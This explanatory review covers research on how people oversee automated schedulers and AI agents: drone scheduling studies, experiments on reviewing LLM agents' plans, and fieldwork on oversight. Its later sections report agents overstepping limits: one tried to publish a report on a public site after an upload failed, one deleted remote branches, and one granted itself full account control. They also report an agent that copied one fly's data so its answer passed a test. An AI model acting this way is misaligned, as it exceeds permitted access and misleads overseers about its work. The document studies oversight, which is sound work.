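In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested how often the software should prompt operators. It could produce a new schedule within seconds, but it prompted them only every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Operators could also open the comparison screen at any time.

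More frequent prompts to replan increased operators' workload and made missions less successful. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) report that at least a third of operators ignored the timing of the prompts. Those who followed the prompts got better results with less work. Cummings and colleagues conclude that operators who ignore the prompts and force rapid schedule changes add to their workload and stop the vehicles from working at full capacity.

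This result counts against the advice to keep people as involved as possible. The operators who ignored the prompts were involved, and often more active than the software recommended, but their missions went worse.

The "consensus" in the title is about when to consider a new schedule. An operator who opened the comparison screen at every prompt but rejected every proposal would still have followed the prompts, so the study does not show that people do better by accepting whatever the software proposes.

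The study also can't establish that ignoring the prompts caused the poor results, because the researchers set the intervals between prompts but the operators chose whether to follow them. Someone who was losing track of targets may have called up new schedules because the mission was already going badly. Participants with video game experience followed the prompts more and performed better, so some of the difference in performance may come from skill at this kind of task.

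### How often to ask for approval

In a 2012 experiment, Clare and colleagues gave 29 operators a dial to set the interval between prompts anywhere from one second to six minutes, or to turn the prompts off. Each operator completed three 15-minute sessions, each with a different starting interval.

| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Median of the average intervals used |
|---|---|---|
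| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds |

(The medians leave out the ten sessions in which an operator turned the prompts off.)

The starting interval strongly influenced the setting people used, which matters because many people never change software defaults. It also affected mission performance. Operators who started at 30 seconds found the fewest targets and tracked them for the shortest time, while those who started at 45 seconds destroyed the most hostile targets.

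Extra schedule changes do not seem to explain the poor results at 30 seconds. Neither the average time between visits to the comparison screen nor the share of time operators were busy differed significantly between the three starting intervals. The alerts themselves may have distracted people from identifying targets, since an operator who kept the 30-second setting could hear up to 30 in a session, compared with seven at 120 seconds. Alternatively, one scenario may have been harder than the others. The researchers considered the three similar in difficulty but did not report how they paired scenarios with starting intervals.

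The dial helped operators keep their workload steady but did not improve performance overall. The intervals they chose did not correlate significantly with their results, so there is no sign that they found the setting that suited them best.

A simple formula shows why the best interval lies between very frequent and very rare prompts. Suppose each review costs c points because the operator neglects other work. As the situation changes, the schedule becomes outdated, so that t seconds after a review it is losing g × t points per second compared with a new one. With T seconds between reviews,

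average loss per second = c ÷ T + g × T ÷ 2

The loss is smallest when the interval between prompts is T = √(2c ÷ g). If c is 15 and g is 0.005 (both invented values), the best interval is about 77 seconds. Prompting every 45 or 120 seconds increases the loss only slightly, but prompting every 30 seconds increases it by almost half. If schedules became outdated four times as fast, the best interval would be half as long.

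Prompting at a fixed interval still interrupts people when they have little to gain. Prompting them only when a new schedule offers enough gain to justify the time spent reviewing it would be better, and the 5% threshold in the simulation serves roughly this purpose. But the software estimates the gain itself, so it would not prompt anyone about an error like the missing certificate in the nurses' rota, and operators who look only when prompted may never find such an error.

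### Warnings about future overload

*The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, an earlier simulation study by Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, tested software that warned operators when they were about to have too much to do. Each participant supervised four aircraft attacking enemy air defences, under an initial plan that gave every target a time window. Participants revised the plan when something unexpected happened, armed and fired the weapons, and could ask commanders to move a target's window back. Commanders almost always agreed to requests made 15 minutes ahead, but never to requests made at the last moment.

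One version displayed the next 15 minutes as a plain timeline. Another highlighted periods when two or more aircraft would need the operator at the same time, and recommended which target to delay. Participants with the recommendations did significantly worse than those with the plain timeline when they had to handle 13 changes, and no better with seven. The researchers had expected the recommendations to improve performance.

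The recommended delays removed one conflict but sometimes created another, because attacking one target later also pushed back the aircraft's remaining targets. The predictions were also less reliable 15 minutes ahead than five minutes ahead. Participants kept requesting delays to tidy up the future schedule and neglected aircraft that needed immediate attention. The evidence is limited because the experiment had only 12 participants, whom the researchers divided among more versions than these two.

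In a second experiment with 15 new participants, Cummings and colleagues tested a preview that let operators see how a delay would affect the schedule before they requested it. One group's preview covered only the aircraft whose target the operator wanted to delay, while another group's covered all four aircraft. A third group had no preview.

Participants who saw a preview of a delay's effects on one aircraft performed best. Those who saw the effects on all four did no better than those without a preview, despite having more complete information. They switched options on and off an average of 18 times, compared with nine, apparently because they found it hard to tell what a delay would change. A reviewer who sees too many of a plan's consequences at once may therefore be unable to judge any of them.

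This experiment comes closest to separating necessary changes from needless ones. A late arrival was an error in the schedule, because the aircraft would certainly miss its target. If two aircraft would need the operator at the same time, the operator might still cope. The best performers dealt with the late arrivals and requested few delays. Performance correlated at 0.55 with the number of late arrivals people addressed and at −0.55 with the number of delays they requested. With 15 people, both correlations are very uncertain, and the article doesn't report what share of the late arrivals people noticed.

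The warnings in the first experiment had highlighted conflicts, which were less important than late arrivals. Late arrivals were visible on the timeline but stood out much less. Cummings and colleagues conclude that a display should make information prominent in proportion to its importance.

### Suggested and forced switches of attention

Software can also interfere with how a person divides attention between vehicles. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey had 24 pairs of people search a simulated disaster area, with 24 robots for each pair. The robots explored on their own while the participants watched the video feeds and marked victims on a map. In half the pairs, each person controlled 12 robots, and in the other half, the two people shared control of all 24.

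Every pair worked under three conditions. In one, they received no alerts. In another, after a participant had spent 30 seconds with the same robot, an alert suggested switching to a different one, but the participant could ignore it. In the third, the software also forced a switch to a randomly chosen robot five seconds after the alert.

The alerts did not change how many victims people found or how many mistakes they made. They did affect speed when each person had their own 12 robots:

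| Alert | Average time from a victim appearing on camera to being marked |
|---|---|
| Suggested switch | 88 seconds |
| No alert | 103 seconds |
| Forced switch | 129 seconds |

The three conditions differed significantly overall (p = 0.024), but Gao and colleagues do not report whether a suggestion was significantly better than no alert. When the pairs shared the robots, the alerts did not significantly change this time, perhaps because one person could deal with a victim while the other was busy.

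Gao and colleagues suggest that forced switches interrupted people's work and made them spend time regaining situation awareness. The time limit may also have contributed. The researchers chose 30 seconds partly because people in an earlier experiment had needed about 35 seconds on average to mark a victim after selecting a robot. A forced switch at 35 seconds would therefore cut off many ordinary searches shortly before they succeeded. Someone who can see a victim on the screen has a good reason to stay, and can do so if the switch is only suggested.

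The experiment also recorded people correcting their own errors, rather than the software's, by deleting marks that were in the wrong place or repeated an earlier mark. Pairs who shared the robots deleted an average of 8.3 marks per session, compared with 6.0 for the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). Among the pairs who shared, those who talked more made fewer errors. A second person who can see the same information may be a better safeguard than an alert, although pairs who talk more may differ in other ways.

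### Setting the goals instead of editing the schedule

An operator who keeps correcting the same fault in every new schedule might do better to change the software's goals. Clare and colleagues tested this with 30 people, mostly students, using three versions of their simulation. The first version had fixed goals. In the second, the operator could choose one of five goals at a time: covering the area, carrying out search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. In the third, the operator could choose any combination of the five.

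The software gave each selected goal a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero unless selected. In simplified form, if an operator ticked area coverage and tracking, the software looked for the schedule with the highest value of

1 × area + 0.05 × search tasks + 1 × tracking + 0 × destruction + 0.05 × fuel efficiency

Each participant flew two 20-minute missions. The instructions stayed the same throughout one mission and changed every five minutes in the other.

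Setting goals did not significantly improve overall results. Operators who could combine goals were the most confident and rated their own performance highest, but they performed no better overall. They were, however, better than operators with fixed goals at reclassifying unknown targets when new information arrived, which the researchers used as one measure of situation awareness.

Operators who could select only one goal found more targets during the first five minutes of the changing mission, when they were told to search as much of the area as possible. But three of these ten operators then destroyed a hostile target while the instructions forbade it, which nobody in the other two groups did. The operators were there as a safeguard, but these three each made two wrong decisions: they selected destruction as the goal, without which the software could not schedule the attack, and they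 approved the launch.

Clare and colleagues link the forbidden attacks to how much operators interacted with the system. Operators limited to one goal changed it about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 times for those who could combine goals, and each change was another chance to make a mistake. The numbers are small, though. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 when the single-goal group is compared with the other two groups combined, but 0.21 when it is compared with either one alone.

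Goal setting works best when the software has the right facts but the wrong priorities. It can't correct a schedule based on missing or false information. A pilot who distrusted the forecast for the area between two thunderstorms could not have expressed that doubt by giving more weight to fuel or arrival time.

People's goals also complicate the evidence that intervention does harm. Clare and colleagues describe an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned aircraft missions. The plans scored best on mission time and target value when people could not change the software's goals. In interviews, however, participants said that they had also considered risk. A sensible person may therefore prefer a plan that scores worse on the researchers' measures.

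### Correcting an error or replacing a sound schedule

A change to a schedule can have four results:

| Schedule before the change | Schedule after the change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Sound | The operator has corrected an error |
| Wrong | Still wrong | The error remains and the operator has lost time |
| Sound | Still sound | The operator has lost time |
| Sound | Wrong | The operator has introduced an error |

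The experiments with the search vehicles do not distinguish between these results, because the researchers did not establish whether each schedule was right before the operator changed it. They measured the combined effect of all the changes over a mission. This shows that too much intervention can do more harm than good, but not how many errors the operators corrected or how many sound schedules they replaced. An operator who performed poorly might have corrected several errors but lost more through distraction than the corrections gained.

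An operator who changes the schedule can do harm even if the new one is just as good. Comparing schedules takes time away from identifying targets, which the software can't do. A change can also waste a journey by redirecting a vehicle that has almost reached its destination. In other cases, operators replace a good schedule with a worse one, as people sometimes do when they edit a language model's good plans.

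Despite these results, people can sometimes improve schedules by intervening. Clare and colleagues cite vehicle-routing experiments in which they did, though some people were much better at it than others. In most of the earlier studies reviewed in the paper, people had more time and the situation did not change while they planned. In the search missions, by contrast, targets moved and messages arrived while the operator was reading.

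None of these experiments included a mission in which the software ran the schedule alone, so they cannot show whether the operators improved on the software. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether their participants performed better than the system could have on its own.

Researchers could answer much of this with a simulator. Whenever an operator changed a schedule, the researchers could save the mission state and run it forward once with the old schedule and once with the new one. They know where the hidden targets are, so they could count how many changes helped and how many did harm. They would have to assume that the operator would make the same later decisions in both runs, which becomes less realistic the further ahead they look. To measure a detection rate, they would also need to plant errors in some proposed schedules and record whether operators rejected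 or repaired those schedules.

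## People who review a language model's plan for everyday tasks

The operators in the search missions approved schedules that their software had reduced to a few percentages. A language model can write out its plan in ordinary sentences, which makes the plan look much easier to check. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. In the study, 248 people completed six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card, with an AI agent that first wrote a plan and then carried it out.

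The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model already dated when the study appeared. It worked in a simulation, so no real money was at stake. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They earned about £8 an hour, plus 5 pence for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups:

- **Neither:** 63 people accepted the plan and the agent's actions as they came.
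- **Checking only:** 64 people could not change the plan, but could approve or change each action.
- **Editing only:** 61 people could change the plan, but not the actions that followed.
- **Both:** 60 people could do both.

All of them saw a complete plan before doing any planning of their own, like the pilots who received automatic route proposals.

### Plans in numbered steps

The agent wrote each plan as an outline with up to three levels, numbered 1, 1.1 and 1.1.1. To carry out the plan, it turned each top-level step and its substeps into a single action, such as logging in to a bank account. If a step described two actions, the agent would leave one out. A tutorial explained this format beforehand, and people who edited plans could open a list of the agent's available actions.

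People allowed to edit the plan could rewrite, add or delete steps, or split one top-level step into two. They had to finish editing before the agent started work.

People who could check actions saw each one on a card, with details such as the amount and the currency. They could let it proceed, tell the agent what to change, or override it by choosing another action and filling in the details themselves. After seeing the result of an action, they could have the agent repeat it, but they could not go back and change the plan.

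The researchers had a correct sequence of actions for each task. They rated every plan, including the edited ones, on a five-point scale:

1. The plan leaves out part of the request.
2. The plan covers the request but breaks the format, for example by putting two actions in one step.
3. At least one step calls for a different action from the correct sequence.
4. The actions are right, but some details are missing or wrong.
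5. The plan covers the whole request with all the necessary details.

| Task | Flaw in the agent's plan | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make two currency transactions | Both transactions are in one step | 2 |
| 2. Pay off a credit card | No step looks up the full card number | 3 |
| 3. Book a television repair | The last step matches no available action | 3 |
| 4. Set and change alarms | None | 5 |
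| 5. Book a return flight | None | 5 |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | None | 5 |

### Two transactions in one step

In task 1, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. Step 1 of the plan is to log in to the account. Step 2, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", includes both the purchase (2.1) and the sale (2.2). When the agent carried out this plan, it logged in and bought the euros, then stopped without making the second transaction.

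Someone who compares the plan with the request will find nothing missing, because the plan includes both transactions, with the right amounts and a line to confirm that each has gone through. To see the error, the reader has to remember that the agent performs one action per top-level step, and then count the actions in step 2. The error is easily fixed with the "Split step" button, which can turn 2.2 into its own step.

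About 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions, and none of the other 127 did. People who could check actions could replace the purchase with something else, but they could not add the missing sale.

The flaw is partly a product of the experiment, since an agent that can take several actions per step would not have it. He and colleagues acknowledge that agents often take several actions per step in practice. But a plain-language plan can hide this kind of problem in any system, because the reader sees the sentences and not how the software will interpret them.

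The plan for the television repair had a similar problem. Its last step was to send the user the reservation number, which seems helpful, but the agent had no action for sending anything. In the researchers' example, the agent submitted the repair request a second time instead. A participant could have discovered the mismatch only by comparing the step with the list of available actions.

### Trust in flawed and correct plans

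For each plan, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted that carrying it out could provide a correct outcome. The researchers scored the answers as follows:

calibrated trust = 1 if the person trusts a plan rated 5, or distrusts a plan rated below 5; otherwise 0

The average scores for each task were:

| Task | Neither | Checking only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency (flawed) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
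| 2. Credit card (flawed) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 3. Repair (flawed) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 4. Alarms (correct) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5. Flight (correct) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 6. Trip (correct) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 for the flawed plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the correct ones. He and colleagues had expected editing a plan to make people more critical of it, as debugging does. Editing did not significantly improve the scores on any task, and it lowered them on the alarm task.

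The researchers conclude that people calibrate their trust when a plan is good but not when it is flawed. A simpler explanation is that most people trusted every plan. Someone who did so would score 1 on every correct plan and 0 on every flawed one, for an average of 0.5, and each of the four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51.

The two groups that could not edit the plans allow a stricter test, because everyone in them judged the same plans. Their scores, converted back into numbers of people, imply that they distrusted 48 of the 381 flawed plans they saw, a detection rate of about 13%, and also 48 of the 381 correct plans. Their sensitivity (d′) was therefore about zero, meaning that as a group they could not tell flawed plans from correct ones. The hospital staff who judged scheduling advice had a d′ of about 2.4.

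This result is more striking because all three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, and all three correct plans were for less risky ones. Participants who perceived more risk trusted plans less, so caution about money could have made them distrust the flawed plans more, even if nobody had noticed a flaw.

He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of each request. One participant found planning difficult and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". A bad plan cost participants only a 5 pence bonus, and they might have read more carefully if their own savings had been at stake.

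### A flawed plan that usually worked

The credit card task shows a weakness in the measure of calibrated trust. The user gives only the last five digits of the card, and the plan has no step to find the rest. The researchers rated this plan 3, so anyone who trusted it is counted as having misplaced their trust. But in the group that could neither edit nor check, about 79% trusted the plan, and the agent completed the task correctly 78% of the time. A person who knew that success rate would have had good reason to trust the plan, but would have scored zero on this measure.

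However, an appendix to the same paper says that the agent cannot complete the whole task correctly without the full card number. Both statements can be true only if the agent sometimes found the number without being told to, or if the scoring accepted the five digits. In the second case, the plan worked less than 78% of the time, and distrust may have been justified.

The trip to Japan has the opposite problem. Its plan scored a 5, so the 81% of the same group who trusted it count as well calibrated, but only 6% of them got a correct result. Participants answered a question about the outcome, whereas the score depended on the text of the plan.

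Participants' trust is just as uninformative when plans are judged by their results instead. In the group that could neither edit nor check, plans for the currency, repair and trip tasks failed more often than they worked, while plans for the other three tasks usually worked. Members of this group distrusted 25 of the 189 plans for tasks that usually failed and 25 of the 189 for tasks that usually worked.

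### What editing repaired and what it damaged

The share of participants who ended with a correct result varied much more between tasks than between groups:

| Task | Neither | Checking only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. Repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| 5. Flight | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
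| 6. Trip | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing made a significant difference on two tasks. Among everyone who could edit, correct results rose from 0 to 12% on the currency transaction task but fell from 92% to 79% on the alarm task, where the plan had been correct from the start.

The researchers do not report what people changed in the alarm plan. A careful reader could have damaged it while trying to fix an apparent error, because its first heading is "Set the alarm for every day" but the details beneath it specify Monday to Friday. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times, but split a step, the repair that the currency plan needed, only 126 times.

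Whether people should edit therefore depends on how often the plans are flawed:

editing pays off when share of flawed plans × average gain > share of correct plans × average loss

In this study, editing raised the share of correct results by about 2.5 percentage points on average for flawed plans and lowered it by about 6.6 points for correct ones. At those rates, editing would improve results overall only if more than about 72% of plans were flawed. This figure is very rough, because on most of the tasks the effect of editing could be due to chance. But it suggests that editing helps less as models improve, unless people edit less when they have no clear reason to.

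### Checking actions instead of plans

Checking each action clearly helped on one task, the trip to Japan. The plan told the agent to show the user several itineraries and ask them to choose one. When the agent worked without supervision, it usually chose the first itinerary itself, although only the second matched the request, and then booked hotels for the wrong route. The written plan was correct, so no one could have caught this error by reading it beforehand.

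About 23% of the people who could check actions ended with the right trip, compared with 5% of those who could not. More than three quarters of the people who could check still accepted a wrong result. To find the mistake, they had to compare the itinerary with a request that listed seven sights or activities, departure and return times, a fixed date for one visit and a price limit for hotels.

A good plan did not guarantee a good result on the other tasks either. The agent produced a wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases in which the plan had the top rating, or about a third. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right action but got a detail wrong, and in most of the rest it failed to produce a valid action. Agents may also abandon the plan that a user has read. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that agents in a common plan-and-act arrangement preserved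 the structure of their declared plan in only 22 to 45% of runs.

People also found it easier to judge what the agent had done than what it planned to do. Among the 127 who could not edit, about 20 distrusted the plan for the currency transactions and about 58 distrusted the outcome after the agent had carried it out, so the detection rate rose from 16% to 46%. This was not just general suspicion, because in the group that could neither edit nor check, at most about one person in nine misjudged the outcome of the alarm and flight tasks, which nearly always succeeded.

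By the time these people noticed the missing transaction, nobody could change the plan. In real life, the user could sell the dollars afterwards, but a payment to the wrong card might be hard to reverse.

He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in the planning. The overall figures point that way, but chance could easily produce differences this small. People who could check actions got correct results 54% of the time, compared with 50% for those who could not. People who could edit the plan got correct results 51% of the time, compared with 53% for those who could not.

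Both kinds of control increased people's workload. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who could edit plans reported significantly more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Checking actions significantly affected how much effort people reported and how well they felt they had done. Participants were also less confident about whichever stage they controlled, but this lower confidence did not help them distinguish good plans or results from bad ones.

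Asking for approval less often would reduce people's work, but the timing matters. In the trip to Japan, a check between choosing the route and booking the hotels could have prevented the wrong bookings, whereas a check at the end could only reveal them. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares these two approaches in an experiment. An agent asks for confirmation either at points chosen by a model to minimise total time or only at the end, which is the usual practice. The errors come from real failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item in a shopping cart. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and accuracy for each task so they could isolate the effect of when people check.

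### Planning together with newer agents

More recent software gives people more ways to take part. In *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a system for scientists, a person and an agent write a plan in a shared document and carry out its steps together. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a research prototype from Microsoft, can use a web browser, write code and handle files. It lists its plan as plain-language steps, which the user can edit directly or change by sending a message, and it starts only after the user accepts the plan. The user can then pause it or take over the browser at any time, and it asks for approval before important actions.

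Mozannar and colleagues give several reasons for users and the agent to plan together. It can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong task. It also lets users contribute what they know, for example that only the manufacturer sells a certain laptop charger, and in some areas people plan better than the agent. Users who have seen the plan can also monitor the agent less closely while it works, but this is a risk as well, because people who relaxed after reading the plan for the trip to Japan would not have noticed that the itinerary was wrong.

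In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people find errors in the prototype's work. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company, all familiar with AI agents, used the prototype for three tasks at once. They could review and edit each plan before the agent began.

One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six participants in these cases noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer. A plan to look up the ticket prices is sound, so reviewing it would not have revealed the problem.

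By default, the prototype displayed a long record of the agent's steps, with screenshots and summaries, which participants found tedious to read. In the second study, the researchers tried three shorter displays with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first. This time the agent had already finished, and participants had to decide whether its answer was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted |
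|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 |
| Text with links to the evidence | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 |

The flowchart, which most resembles a plan, did worst. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The people who trusted the two currency transactions in one step may have reasoned the same way. A sensible series of steps is evidence that the agent understood the task, but not that it performed each step correctly.

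The best display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wanted no guest tickets. Such a list can help people notice what information the agent lacks. In the nurses' rota, an entry stating that the software assumed every nurse was qualified for every task would have prompted a check of the training register. This works only if somebody identifies the assumption, and in the study the researchers wrote the lists by hand.

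The comparison is also weak because each display had different questions, and some may have been harder than others. The researchers therefore built a new interface around requirements and assumptions, and tested it in a third study with another small group of 12. Participants found errors faster, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the old display.

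Explanations may help more when they are about the plan itself. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found that people judged a language model's plans more accurately when the plans came with explanations. Letting the model refine its plans made people trust it more but did not significantly improve their judgement. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the model's own explanations might work less well, especially if they repeat the plan's mistakes.

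People can also question the planner instead of reading its explanation. In an experiment described in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), 131 people planned a family's afternoon without enough time to fit in every activity. Sixty-five chose questions from a fixed list, while the other 66 could also ask in their own words through a language model. They had to find the most valuable combination of activities, so the task measures how well people plan with a computer's help, not whether they notice an error in a finished plan.

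### From noticing an error to repairing the plan

The people who saw that the agent had made only one currency transaction could not revise the plan. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, tested software that lets people move back and forth between planning and execution. The software shows the plan as boxes joined by lines. Each box is a step for a specialised agent, such as one that searches the web or one that does arithmetic. Users can run a single box, look at the result and change the plan before continuing.

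Thirteen people from an industrial research laboratory each answered eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. They began with a plan written by GPT-4o that could contain errors. In one session, they could edit boxes by hand or ask the model to rewrite the whole plan. In the other, they could also have the model rewrite a selected part, and merge or split steps.

Participants answered 71% of the questions correctly with the basic tools (37 of 52) and 63% with the full set (33 of 52), although the researchers had expected the extra tools to produce better plans. The difference is only four questions, so it may be due to chance. Participants did find editing the plan less mentally demanding with the full set. He, Kim and colleagues conclude that making sure an edit fits the rest of the plan is harder than making the edit. They also noticed that participants checked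 intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted plausible ones without checking, apparently because they were tired.

Ten of the 13 participants preferred to review the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to find what to fix. The study does not report which approach found more errors. The results from the currency task favour running the plan early if the actions are harmless or the run is simulated. He and colleagues propose such a trial run, after which the user can decide whether to revise the plan or supervise its execution.

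A language model may fail to repair a plan even when it is told about the error. He, Kim and colleagues damaged a set of working plans, for example by removing a step, and then told the model exactly how to undo the damage. Some of the plans were for school-level maths problems, so the researchers could run the repaired plans and check the answers. When the model saw and rewrote the whole plan, 84% of the answers were correct. This fell to 55% when it saw and rewrote only the damaged part, and to 13% when that meant restoring a missing step.

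Participants in the user study worried about letting the model rewrite everything, which they compared to rolling dice. Their fear was somewhat exaggerated, since the model left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average in the tests. But a single unwanted change can introduce a new error, and the user has to review the whole plan again to find it.

If a person notices 70% of the errors in a set of plans and the model correctly repairs 84% of those, only 59% of the errors are fixed. No people took part in these repair tests, and the model received a precise instruction each time. Users who can say only that something looks wrong would probably get fewer successful repairs.

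## Supervising AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks

In the 2025 plan-editing experiment, the plan stayed fixed once the agent started work. Agents on longer tasks revise their plans when a tool fails or a file is missing, so they may carry out a different plan from the one a person approved.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an AI agent that changed its approach partway through a task. (Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software.) The agent, working inside the company, tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, and an automated check stopped it. Someone reviewing a plan to upload the report to the internal drive would have had no reason to object, because the plan would not have mentioned the public site.

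Many of the changes an agent makes to a plan are sensible, so a supervisor can't treat every change as an error. They have to judge whether they would have approved it.

Long tasks also give errors time to spread. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes drift, in which an agent moves away from an explicit goal, plan or policy, from contamination, in which it keeps a wrong result and uses it in later steps. Even an agent with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, if the steps are independent.

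### The gap between goal, plan and execution

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the space between what a user asks for and what an agent does. Errors can enter when the agent turns the goal into a plan, and again when it turns the plan into actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that made the wrong plan from a user's goal. The user asked it to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and set about deleting them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case at the company, an agent made a mistake in carrying out a sound plan. It had to set up read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full control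 over the account.

Passi and Singh argue that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action, because the agent also decides how to do the task. To oversee an agent effectively, they say, users must know enough about what it can and can't do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three conditions, because users must be able to tell when to pause the agent.

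In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders had put most effort into intervention, and sometimes into control. Passi and Singh say this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

### A correct average from one fly

Part of the report comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do ordinary research tasks. One task used videos of fruit flies near a small light. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare speeds with the light on and off.

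The laboratory calculates the averages for each fly separately and then averages those across the group. The agent instead picked one fly and used its data for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the test's accepted range.

A small example with invented speeds, in millimetres per second, shows how this can happen:

| Fly | Light off | Light on | Difference |
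|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Group average | 10 | 16 | 6 |

An agent that uses fly B for the whole group gets all three averages exactly right. If it had picked fly A, it would have reported a difference of 1 instead of 6. Copying fly B also makes all three flies appear to react in the same way, although their real differences range from 1 to 11.

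The scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how it had got from the data to the answer, and the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". They could recognise the error because they knew the correct method and had a record of the agent's work. Someone who saw only the final averages would not have had that record, and an untrained reader might not have known the correct method either.

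Asking for each fly's averages would probably have exposed the problem quickly, since every row would have been the same. But this team's job is to look for failures in agents, and a user who just needs the number has less reason to ask. The fieldwork does not show how often agents take such shortcuts or how often people miss them.

### Checking before, during and after the work

Passi and Singh describe three ways people can oversee an agent. Steering happens before the agent starts and involves setting its limits and giving it guidance. Real-time monitoring happens while the agent works, and post-hoc auditing happens after it has finished.

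| When | What a check can reveal | What it can't reveal or do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | A misunderstood goal, a missing step, excessive permissions | Shortcuts, failed tools and changes of plan that come later |
| During the work | A departure from the plan, or an odd intermediate result, while there is still time to stop | Errors that leave no visible sign, or that occur while nobody is watching |
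| After the work | The result, and whether the agent used an acceptable method | It can't prevent harm, and may miss whatever the record leaves out |

A scientist could prevent the shortcut with the flies by spelling out the method in the instructions before the agent starts work. The laboratory team debated how much detail to include. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one. Detailed instructions also return much of the planning to the person, and they cover only errors the person has thought of.

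While an agent is working, a well-chosen indicator can be more useful to its supervisor than a complete record. In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in opposition, something has gone wrong.

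The same task also shows that such a sign can miss errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. The legs still alternate on the plot and the program reports no error, but each label belongs to the wrong moment. Passi and Singh use this case to illustrate real-time monitoring, but the team doesn't watch its agents continuously. The case therefore shows what a monitor could look for rather than how well people monitor a running agent.

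Live monitoring also requires the person to be watching at the right moment. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent assumed that a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium did not live in Washington State, which affected the ticket price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

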